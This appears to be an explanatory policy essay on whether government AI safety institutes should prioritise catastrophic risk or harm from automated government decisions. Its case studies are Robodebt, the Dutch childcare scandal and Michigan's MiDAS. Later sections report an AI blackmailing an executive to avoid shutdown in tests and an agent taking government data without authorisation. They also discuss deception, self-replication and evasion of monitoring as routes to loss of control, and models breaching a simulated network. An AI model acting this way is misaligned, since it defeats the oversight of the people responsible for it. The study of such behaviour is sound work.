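# How government AI safety bodies should choose between catastrophic risk and harm from automated decisions in public agencies

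## What these public bodies are and what they are asked to choose between

Since late 2023, governments on several continents have set up small expert bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise ministers on the risks. Most are called "AI safety institute" or something similar. They have little money and almost no legal power, and even their supporters disagree about what they should work on. One camp wants them to prioritize the risk that very capable AI causes a catastrophe or escapes human control. Another wants them to address harm that people already suffer, including when public agencies let a program decide who receives a benefit or owes a debt. Australia debated this publicly while it was building its own institute in 2026.

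### The Australian dispute

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia committed to creating an AI safety institute. It announced one eighteen months later, on 25 November 2025. In the meantime, The Strategist complained in *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) that Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that had not met its commitments. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, promised in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the institute would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, advise where laws might need updating and help to hold AI companies to Australian law.

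By the time it announced the institute, the government had moved away from a single AI Act, a central AI regulator and an expert advisory body, and had chosen to leave AI harms to existing regulators and agencies, ABC News reported in May 2026. People who had wanted any of those things now had one small institute to lobby, and they began on the day of the announcement. Australians for AI Safety, in *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), called the institute a "great start" but warned that its leadership and mission would be critical. By March, Crikey's *Australia is Getting an AI Safety Institute* (2026) counted three groups competing over whether the institute should focus on future risks, present dangers or work with foreign counterparts. International work has been the least divisive of the three, and ABC News mentioned only the other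 two when it described the debate in May.

The appointment of Kate Conroy as head did not settle the matter, because her record could appeal to either camp. Conroy is a philosopher and air force reservist who had helped bring an AI system into a military patrol aircraft. Before that, she had worked on rules for the Queensland government's own use of AI.

Charlton gave the fullest official answer in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney on 7 July 2026 that divided the subject into "two horizons". The near-term horizon covers apps and chatbots that children use, AI in medical devices, the surveillance of workers, and the fairness of automated decisions about people's financial welfare. He described this as ordinary, foundational work, close to Australia's existing consumer and product regulation. The frontier horizon covers AI systems that act with less oversight at each step, the spread of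 dangerous biological knowledge, chatbots that sway what millions of people believe, and above all misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Charlton said the defining question of AI safety is "whether humans remain in control of what AI does".

His evidence came from tests. In one, a model managing a fictional company's email found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton added that researchers had engineered the situation and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He did not know that on 18 June, less than three weeks before he spoke, an OpenAI agent had taken information without authorisation from a federal Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the government in September, and in November the prime minister announced plans for a separate AI safety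 regulator, as the Associated Press reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

### What the bodies do and what they cannot do

The United Kingdom founded the first of these institutes in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first global summit on AI safety. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in 2025. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. All Tech Is Human, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, defines AI safety institutes in general by the same three tasks.

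Other governments quickly copied the model. An international network formed in May 2024 with ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*. The members committed to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI development. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the Centre for Future Generations, observed that each was largely free to decide what that meant.

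Testing is the most distinctive part of the job. An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. The staff get access to the model, usually from the company that built it, set it tasks and record what happens. They might ask it to break into a simulated computer network. They might also attack its safeguards, by hand or with automated prompts, to see whether it will give out instructions that it ought to refuse. The UK department listed four areas for early evaluations:

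- capabilities that help people do harm, for instance in cybercrime, biology or chemistry
- effects on society, including privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of the safeguards around a system
- abilities that could lead to loss of control

So the founders of the first institute put both kinds of risk on the list and left the order of priority open.

The rest of the work is mostly advice and cooperation. Australia's AI Safety Institute says in *About us* that it will give regulators and agencies technical information to help them keep up with new systems. It also takes part in joint tests with its foreign counterparts, who have examined how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or enable fraud.

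These bodies usually cannot make anyone act. The UK department set up its institute to share information voluntarily, stated that it was not a regulator, and gave it no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute does not certify systems as safe. The Australian institute works with the leading AI companies under memorandums of understanding, which either side can decline to sign. It cannot compel a company to give it access. If its staff find a dangerous capability, they can warn ministers and publish, but they cannot halt the product. The institute has no more power over the rest of government. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the December 2025 National AI Plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, left agencies and regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields. An agency that runs a faulty benefits tool may ask the institute for help,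 but it can ignore the advice.

### Automated decision-making

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely determine, an official decision about a person. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), a policy paper from the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, defines the term more broadly to include software that only assists an official. Chaney acknowledges that such software can make decisions quicker and more consistent when agencies design and govern it well. The term covers systems that work in very different ways, and treating them as one thing causes a lot of confusion.

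The simplest automated decision system is a fixed formula, a rule that a person writes and a computer applies to every case. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, used one. Anyone who can see the formula can check it by hand. An error in the formula affects everyone in the same position in the same way, and the computer can repeat it hundreds of thousands of times before anyone stops it.

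A learned risk score comes from a model trained on past cases, not from a rule that someone wrote. Suppose a welfare office trains a statistical model on the files of ten thousand past fraud investigations. The model gives each new claimant a score between 0 and 1, based on how closely the claim resembles those that investigators found to be fraudulent, and officials investigate the claimants with the highest scores. The office can measure how often the score is right, but it may be unable to tell a claimant why she scored 0.83. If past investigators looked harder at some groups than at others, the model will have learned that pattern from the files.

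An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or code, with limited supervision. An agency might have an agent process a disability claim by collecting the medical records, writing to the doctor about a missing page, comparing the file with the eligibility rules and drafting the decision. The steps can differ from claim to claim, so an official who checks only the final decision may miss the step that went wrong. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum* (2026) reports that a researcher at the Sydney forum raised this problem about agents in general, saying that an early mistake can shape every later action and leave no trace in a polished answer.

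Robodebt used a fixed formula, which is hardly AI. An institute whose remit covers AI could reasonably conclude that such a system falls outside that remit, even though Robodebt is the case that Australian critics cite most.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills large numbers of people or damages society in a way that is very hard to reverse. AI could contribute to such an event while doing exactly what its user asked. For example, a model might give a group the expertise it lacked to make a biological weapon.

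Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and that those people cannot readily stop or correct them. Testers cannot safely stage such an event, so they look for the abilities it would require. In 2023 the UK department named three: deceiving human operators, replicating without help, and adapting to human attempts to intervene. Its list of evaluations also covered the use of AI to build more powerful AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise.

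The two ideas overlap, but a loss of control is not always a catastrophe, since an agent can escape its operators for an afternoon and do little damage. *Takeaways* summarises the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that experts are divided on how likely a catastrophic loss of control is. That report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was the common starting point for the Sydney forum.

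### The positions

People who hold the safety-focused position would argue roughly as follows. AI is improving quickly, and some of the possible outcomes are irreversible, so society cannot rely on learning from its mistakes. By the time the evidence is beyond dispute, it may be too late to act, as Charlton said in his speech. Courts, ombudsmen, privacy commissioners and consumer regulators already deal with present harms, and they have powers that an institute lacks. Hardly anyone in government outside the institutes can test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some of the tests draw on secret national security knowledge, so only governments can run them, as the UK department argued when it founded its institute. Ministers also neglect the subject when left to themselves. The director of the Sydney AI Safety Space complained in *A Response To The Australian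 Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government had answered a parliamentary inquiry into AI without discussing how to align advanced systems with moral values.

The harm-focused position starts with people who are already being harmed. Agencies now use software to make decisions about aged care and disability support, and when the software is wrong, the person affected is often ill or poor and cannot see how it reached the result. Kate Chaney, in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), wrote that new tools in aged care and disability insurance leave officials little room to override the computer. She added that nothing had changed more than two years after a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Australian Human Rights Commission set out the questions that matter on this view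 in *Human rights belong at the centre of Australia's AI future*: who bears the risk, who is accountable when something goes wrong, and whether people can understand and challenge a decision about them. People who hold this view would say that a public body should first address harm it can document, above all harm the government itself is doing. Some add that talk of autonomous AI draws attention away from the officials and companies who chose to build, buy and use the systems.

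Many people decline to choose between the two. Late in 2025 the charity Good Ancestors asked 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy what the Australian institute's mission should be. Cyber Daily reported in *Survey* (2026) that 58.2 per cent wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 30.6 per cent wanted only catastrophic risks, and 11.2 per cent wanted only the broader harms. The sample probably leans towards the safety-focused side, because the head of Good Ancestors is also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety and the respondents were specialists in that field rather than, say, welfare lawyers. The nearly three-to-one preference for catastrophic risks among those who chose only one is therefore weak evidence of expert opinion at large. The majority for "both" is more interesting, since one might have expected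 this group to favour catastrophic risks alone. Chaney has also raised both concerns. In the month she warned of a second Robodebt, she argued in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, for Pearls and Irritations, that the institute needed far more money to test frontier models.

A government can attend to both immediate harms and frontier risks by giving each to a different body, but an institute that takes on both has to divide its own staff. Charlton was speaking of the whole government when he said that good AI safety policy keeps the two horizons in view and lets neither crowd out the other. He said his focus that day was the frontier and the institution built to understand it, and the two institute projects he described, on what happens when many AI agents interact and on alignment, both concern the frontier. Conroy made a stronger commitment at the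 same forum. According to Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, she outlined plans for the institute itself to take on immediate harms, with attention to those that fall on the most marginalised people, as well as frontier risks.

### Upstream risks and downstream harms

The National AI Plan divides the institute's remit into upstream AI risks and downstream AI harms. The department defined upstream risks as the capabilities of models, and the ways developers build and train them, that can create or amplify harm. Downstream harms are the effects on people when somebody uses an AI system. The institute is to produce its own technical findings on upstream risks. For downstream harms, it is to monitor, share information and support a coordinated response, while regulators and agencies make the assessments and change the rules where necessary.

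"Upstream" and "downstream" describe where in the chain a problem occurs, not how bad it is. Training data that underrepresents an ethnic minority is an upstream flaw, and it may produce a diagnostic tool that works less well for those patients. *AI safety*, a briefing for the British parliament (Rough, 2026), gives this as an example of harm that begins in development. An epidemic started with a model's help would be a downstream harm. A fixed formula has almost no upstream stage because there is no model to train, so any problems come from how officials wrote and applied the rule.

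### Why there is a choice at all

An institute with enough people could do everything on both lists. Australia's institute has less than A$30 million over four years and was still recruiting in mid-2026, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that the challenge would be to give meaningful support and advice with that funding.

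The same staff also cannot easily switch from one kind of risk to the other. Testing whether a model can get through a defended network requires a background in security engineering and a great deal of computing power. Examining a benefits tool requires knowledge of statistics and administrative law, and access to an agency's case files. Charlton said the two horizons demand different instincts and institutional capability.

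Recruitment also depends on the mission. In the Good Ancestors survey, respondents said a clear mandate to deal with catastrophic risk was among the main things that would attract them to a job at the institute, and nine in ten said an overly bureaucratic culture would put them off. An institute that announced a programme of audits across government departments might attract different applicants, and the people it hired would affect what it could do next.

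Access to models may also depend on funding. Chaney attributes the UK institute's early access to new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to its funding, which is sixteen times that of the Australian body. If she is right, companies give access to evaluators with the resources to produce findings they can use, and a small institute that puts half its effort into other work could find it harder to get that access.

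## Taking stock of harm from automated decisions in government

An official deciding how much weight to give this kind of harm would start with past cases and look for what each system did, how many people it affected, how often it was wrong, how long it ran, what it cost and how it ended. This information is scattered across court judgments, inquiries, audits and agency press releases, and the figures often differ because each source counts something different. Robodebt is the easiest case to start with because a royal commission made thousands of internal government documents public.

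### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Australia's Department of Human Services designed it to find people who had under-reported their wages while they were receiving welfare. Recipients told the department every fortnight what they had earned, and the tax office separately held a figure for each person's earnings over the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the department put the two together:

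1. The system took a person's employment income for the year from tax office data.
2. It spread that income evenly over every fortnight of the year.
3. It compared the averaged figure with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. Where the averaged figure was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person could not prove it, the department demanded repayment of the benefit it supposed it had overpaid.

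Spreading the income evenly was a mistake because many people on welfare do casual or seasonal work, and earn a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging was especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who works full-time after finishing a course can have high earnings and months on benefits in the same tax year.

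A simplified benefit rule shows how large the error could be. Suppose a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. Then her job ends. She spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, earns nothing and correctly reports that she earned nothing. The department has paid her exactly what it owed her. The averaging system would calculate:

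- income of A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight
- an overpayment of (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 in each fortnight on benefit
- a total debt of A$425 × 13 = A$5,525

Her true debt is zero. A better-paid job in the first half of the year would have made the false debt bigger.

Now suppose she had really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while she was on benefit. Her annual income would still be A$26,000, but the A$5,525 would be a genuine debt. The tax office's figure is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Only payslips or bank statements can do that, and the department left her to find them.

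Past earnings were often hard to prove. The department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person who opened a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a casual job five years earlier. If she did not answer, the department kept the averaged figure. It could then deduct the money from her later benefits, take her tax refund or recover it from her bank account. It also passed debts to private collectors.

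### The warnings

Government lawyers raised the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that what counted under the law was the income a person actually earned or received each fortnight, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy advice written at the same time warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the law would need to change. The proposal that reached cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. These are the royal commission's findings, which the judge quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

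Once the scheme was running, people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, often won. The tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. But each ruling settled only the case of the person who had appealed, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else.

By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017 to deal with complaints about how it treated people, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about agencies, opened an inquiry. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and the department restarted it. Nine years later the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. The Ombudsman's external review had reached the wrong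 conclusion because the people under investigation controlled the documents.

The scheme lasted another two and a half years. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The New Daily (2023) reported that the Federal Court also ruled the scheme unlawful that year. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

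### What Robodebt cost

The Australian government unlawfully claimed that about 433,000 people owed it at least A$1.763 billion, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved a first class-action settlement. On average, the government claimed roughly A$4,070 per person and collected A$1,970 from each person who paid.

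Other counts are higher. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The class action covered about 648,000 people. For around 202,000 of them, the department had either calculated the debt from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied, or found no overpayment when it recalculated. 433,000 is the figure to use for the number of people who received a debt based on averaging.

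It is harder to say how wrong the debts were. Averaging alone could not lawfully establish any debt, so in that sense the error rate was 100 per cent. But some people had received too much benefit, and when the department recalculated certain debts from better evidence, it found that some people owed at least as much as they had already paid. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, so it did not need to find out what each person had really owed. The A$1.763 billion is therefore the total unlawfully demanded, and the total overcharge is smaller by an unknown amount.

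The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt, mostly from Robodebt itself. Instead it promised to refund A$751 million and paid A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, after evidence from the royal commission allowed the victims to bring a stronger claim. The two settlements total up to about A$660 million on top of the refunds, not counting the cost of running and unwinding the scheme. Many of those eligible can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The court heard that the last individual payments should arrive in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

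Robodebt was also connected to deaths. In 2021 a mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt she said he did not owe. Other bereaved mothers gave evidence to the royal commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The judge who approved the 2026 settlement referred to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a Robodebt. Under that settlement, a person who was close to someone who died can claim for a psychiatric illness if the debt materially contributed to the death, even if, as is usual with suicide, there were other causes.

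### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials, who ran a childcare benefit that began in 2005, punished small mistakes severely. In 2013 they adopted a model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors and adjusted itself as it processed more cases. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that when the model selected parents, officials suspended their benefits and investigated them without being able to see what had produced the score. Parents who asked which document was missing or which answer was wrong often got no reply.

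Once a family was under investigation, a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's share of the fees was enough for officials to treat the family as fraudulent and demand its benefits back in one lump sum. For example, a parent who received €12,000 in a year and fell €300 short on her own contribution might have owed a few hundred euros under a proportionate rule, but she would have had to repay the full €12,000. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave officials a reason to recover as much as they could whether or not the accusation was right. Families lost their homes, and some parents lost their jobs or their marriages.

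The public learned of the scandal in 2018, and it brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. The government is still compensating victims. By the end of 2025 it had paid more than €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 for each parent it recognised as a victim, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Those figures imply roughly 42,000 recognised victims. More than 69,000 people had applied, according to a government update published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, so officials accepted about three in five applications.

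The model was only part of the cause. The harsh rules on fraud and repayment were older than the model, which Amnesty International calls a "small but important" part of the affair. The model's score affected which parents officials investigated, and the law and the tax authority's policies determined what happened to them next. Removing nationality from the model would have been right, but it would have sent a different group of parents into the same recovery process.

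### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, the unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide automatically whether people claiming unemployment benefit had committed fraud. The system cost US$47 million, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. It used logic trees, which are branching sequences of fixed questions. If a claimant did not return a questionnaire, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the program found that they had committed fraud, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

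MiDAS also averaged wages, spreading the total that an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Suppose a worker earned US$6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the other eight. Averaging gave her US$500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she seemed to have worked throughout her claim and hidden it. Averaging was the reason for 72 per cent of the reversals in one batch of cases that the agency reviewed in 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, about a month after Australia had started Robodebt with the same statistical error.

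Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93 per cent, a figure that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported from an early and partial review. Officials had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The final review was much larger, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for two groups:

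| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Across both groups, the agency reversed about 70 per cent of the findings, or some 44,000. The lower rate in the second group does not show how many errors the investigators caught, because the cases they received may have been different from the start.

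In most of the reversed cases, the state agency concluded that the person had received benefit to which they were not entitled but had not meant to defraud anyone. The distinction mattered a great deal to that person, because the state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from wages and tax refunds. An honest overpayment of US$1,000 could cost them US$4,000 if it was treated as fraud.

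Few people appealed. They had 30 days to do so, and the state's auditor found that many had never received a notice, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, and nobody had appealed in another 62,784, so about one finding in 14 got an independent hearing. The auditor found that only 8 per cent of the appealed fraud findings were upheld. These results showed that the system was failing, but an official who looked only at the number of appeals would have thought that most people accepted its decisions.

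The state refunded more than US$20.8 million after the review. A class action brought another US$20 million, but Carr (2024) noted in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that only about 3,000 people would share it. Nearly 50,000 people had been through the final review. Much of the gap comes from a time limit. The Michigan Supreme Court restricted the case to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022), when MiDAS had already been running for more than a year.

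### Systems in use today

The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reported that four years after the scandal, agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia were still using automated systems to score people for risk of benefit fraud. The systems in Denmark and France assigned a higher risk on the basis of nationality or low income. In May 2026, a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026).

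A parliamentary inquiry in Britain, which reported in September 2026, heard that authorities were using AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds that people often do not know when AI is being used in a way that affects their rights. Someone who does not know that a score exists can hardly contest it, and is unlikely to make a complaint that would lead an auditor to the system.

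This makes it hard to say how common such systems are. One of the few broad surveys covers New South Wales, where a 2024 report found automated decision-making in every portfolio of the state government. The Australian Parliament's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry into AI, describes that finding as likely to apply to all Australian governments. The finding shows how far automation has spread but gives little idea of the danger, because "automated decision-making" is such a broad term. The state made little use of generative AI at the time, though agencies were interested in adding AI predictions to their existing decision processes. The Law Council of Australia told the same inquiry that it was not clear enough which government decisions involved automation.

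A public register of these systems would help. Amnesty International asked the Dutch government for one with detailed information on every such system in the public sector. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments state on their websites when they automate decisions, explain in plain language how the process works, and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. Robodebt shows why experts need to see the rules. A statistician or welfare lawyer who had seen the formula in 2015 could have found the flaw in a few minutes by working through an example like the one above. A register entry that gave only the system's name and purpose, such as "checks reported income against tax data", would not have alerted them to it.

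### How the harm spreads

A caseworker who misunderstands a rule makes mistakes only in her own cases, and a colleague or supervisor may notice that her decisions differ from everyone else's. A mistake in a formula is repeated in every case it applies to, so no decision looks different from the others.

All three governments also made the people they accused find the errors. Australia treated an unexplained difference as a debt. Michigan treated an unreturned questionnaire as a sign of fraud. Dutch officials asked parents for more evidence and would not tell them what was missing. Such rules work tolerably well if people receive the letter, understand it, have kept their records and can get by while they wait for an answer. People on welfare are less likely than most to manage all of that. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia described many of Robodebt's targets as marginalised or vulnerable,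 and "ill-equipped to properly understand or to challenge" what the government said they owed.

A bank that wrongly charged hundreds of thousands of customers would lose some of them and get complaints from the rest. A benefits agency has no competitors, and a person who depends on it for next week's rent may decide that paying a false debt is safer than disputing it. Agencies can then mistake the lack of protest for accuracy. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands also had a financial reason to treat the debts as correct, because they had promised savings or needed to cover the cost of their fraud checks. They counted every false debt that someone paid as a success until a court or inquiry found otherwise.

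Appeals existed in each country, but they were a poor way to find a systematic fault because they came after the demand and dealt with one person at a time. Australia's tribunal repeatedly got the legal point right, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. Litigation, political scandal or senior legal advice eventually stopped these systems by putting pressure on the whole scheme.

### Limits of the record

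Journalists, whistle-blowers and victims' lawyers worked for years to expose these three cases. In Michigan, the records of a data-import fault came out only after a freedom of information request. There may be comparable failures that nobody has found, especially where the sums are small or the people affected do not know that a program was involved. Systems that work well also get little attention. The cases therefore show that the harm can be severe, but they are not a sound basis for estimating what share of automated systems cause it.

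Comparisons with manual work are also rare, and human officials make mistakes too. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had stopped making automatic fraud findings, judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of all the unemployment agency's decisions that came before them. This is the nearest thing to a human baseline in any of the three cases, though the agency's overall error rate was probably lower, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. Anton van den Hengel, a professor who gave evidence to the Senate inquiry, argued that machines have an advantage over people because one can measure and correct a program's bias. The ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society replied that controlling bias in a system's output had not yet proved effective. Van den Hengel's argument also assumes that someone is allowed to test the program, and the Dutch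 and Australian governments kept outsiders away from their systems for years.

Robodebt is better compared with the department's earlier practice of reviewing about 20,000 files a year in which reported income and tax data did not match. Those files had probably yielded most of the overpayments, according to an extract from the royal commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. If so, automation made pursuing a case so cheap that the department went after hundreds of thousands of people whom it would previously have left alone, and who were less likely to owe anything. Comparing error rates per case would miss this, because a human office with the same error rate could never have sent so many letters.

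Most of this harm did not involve AI in the usual sense. MiDAS and Robodebt followed rules that people had written, and only the Dutch system learned from data. An institute that specialises in testing frontier models could have added little to the legal advice of 2014. But the Senate committee noted that simple and AI-based systems raise many of the same concerns about bias, error and accountability, and agencies are now moving towards more complex systems.

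## Taking stock of catastrophic and loss-of-control risk

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so officials have no past cases to study. The evidence consists of tests of what models can do, tests of how they behave, incidents in which a model did something unauthorised but caused little harm, and arguments about what could follow. Officials can learn a good deal about models from this evidence, but much less about how likely a catastrophe is.

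The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is the broadest survey. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The report is little help in choosing between the two kinds of risk because this edition covers only risks from the most capable general-purpose AI and drops bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered.

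On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues ask separately whether a system can escape control, whether it tends to use that ability, and what it can access where it is deployed. A model that can disable its own monitoring may never do so, and if it does, it can do far less damage answering questions for a shoe shop than running part of a power grid.

### How a catastrophe could happen

One route to catastrophe is misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Biology is the gravest case, because a pathogen can keep spreading long after the attacker has stopped. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 frontier models for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

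An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also found it hard to say how much the material obstacles still hold people back, because a complete test would require someone to make the weapon.

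Cyberattacks are easier to study because a laboratory can build a network and let a model attack it. A cyberattack is catastrophic only if it disables something like a power grid or a hospital system so widely and for so long that many people die.

Loss of control can occur without a malicious user, because training can give a model a goal its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This bug is harmless in a game, but if a system with the wrong goal could also deceive its monitors and copy itself to other computers, the people responsible for it might be unable to correct it.

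Systems that society depends on can also fail by accident. Suppose several electricity companies use the same model to balance supply and demand, and it makes the same error everywhere during an unusual heatwave. A whole region could lose power at once, which would also stop water pumps and payments. According to Bengio and colleagues, current techniques reduce AI failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Attackers could cause the same kind of failure on purpose. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, linked the newly found flaws to continuing weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Some researchers also worry that many small losses of human influence could add up over time.

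### The argument for putting catastrophe first

The safety-focused position rests on five premises:

1. The loss could be very large and impossible to undo.
2. AI capability is rising fast.
3. Warning signs already appear in tests.
4. By the time anyone has proof, it may be too late to act.
5. Only governments hold the secret knowledge that some tests require.

Without the point about secret knowledge, the argument would show that somebody should study catastrophe, but not that a government body should.

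The premise about size is easy to abuse, because a person can make any project look urgent by attaching a terrible enough outcome to it, and nobody can check a claim about human extinction against a record. But the argument does not need extinction. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, so a deliberate epidemic could do damage on a scale that has happened before. A large enough catastrophe could also destroy the institutions needed to repair the damage. Robodebt's deaths were irreversible too, but the courts and the treasury survived, so the government could still pay refunds and compensation. This argument is stronger for biological misuse than for loss of control, because the path from a model that does not follow instructions to mass death has more steps that nobody has observed. Even if the possible loss is enormous, an official still has to decide how to weigh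 it when nobody knows its probability.

### How fast capability is rising

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. On 1 December, it published the results from the hardest one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's earlier networks contained a deliberate weak point for models to find, and this one did not. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. It had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave it this objective and no further help. Constantin (2026),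 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs that each OpenAI model solved:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | US$429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | US$168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. It had spent five months on Zero Energy and had expected it to hold for much longer.

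The obvious objection is that Zero Energy was not a real company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network ran automated security software, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
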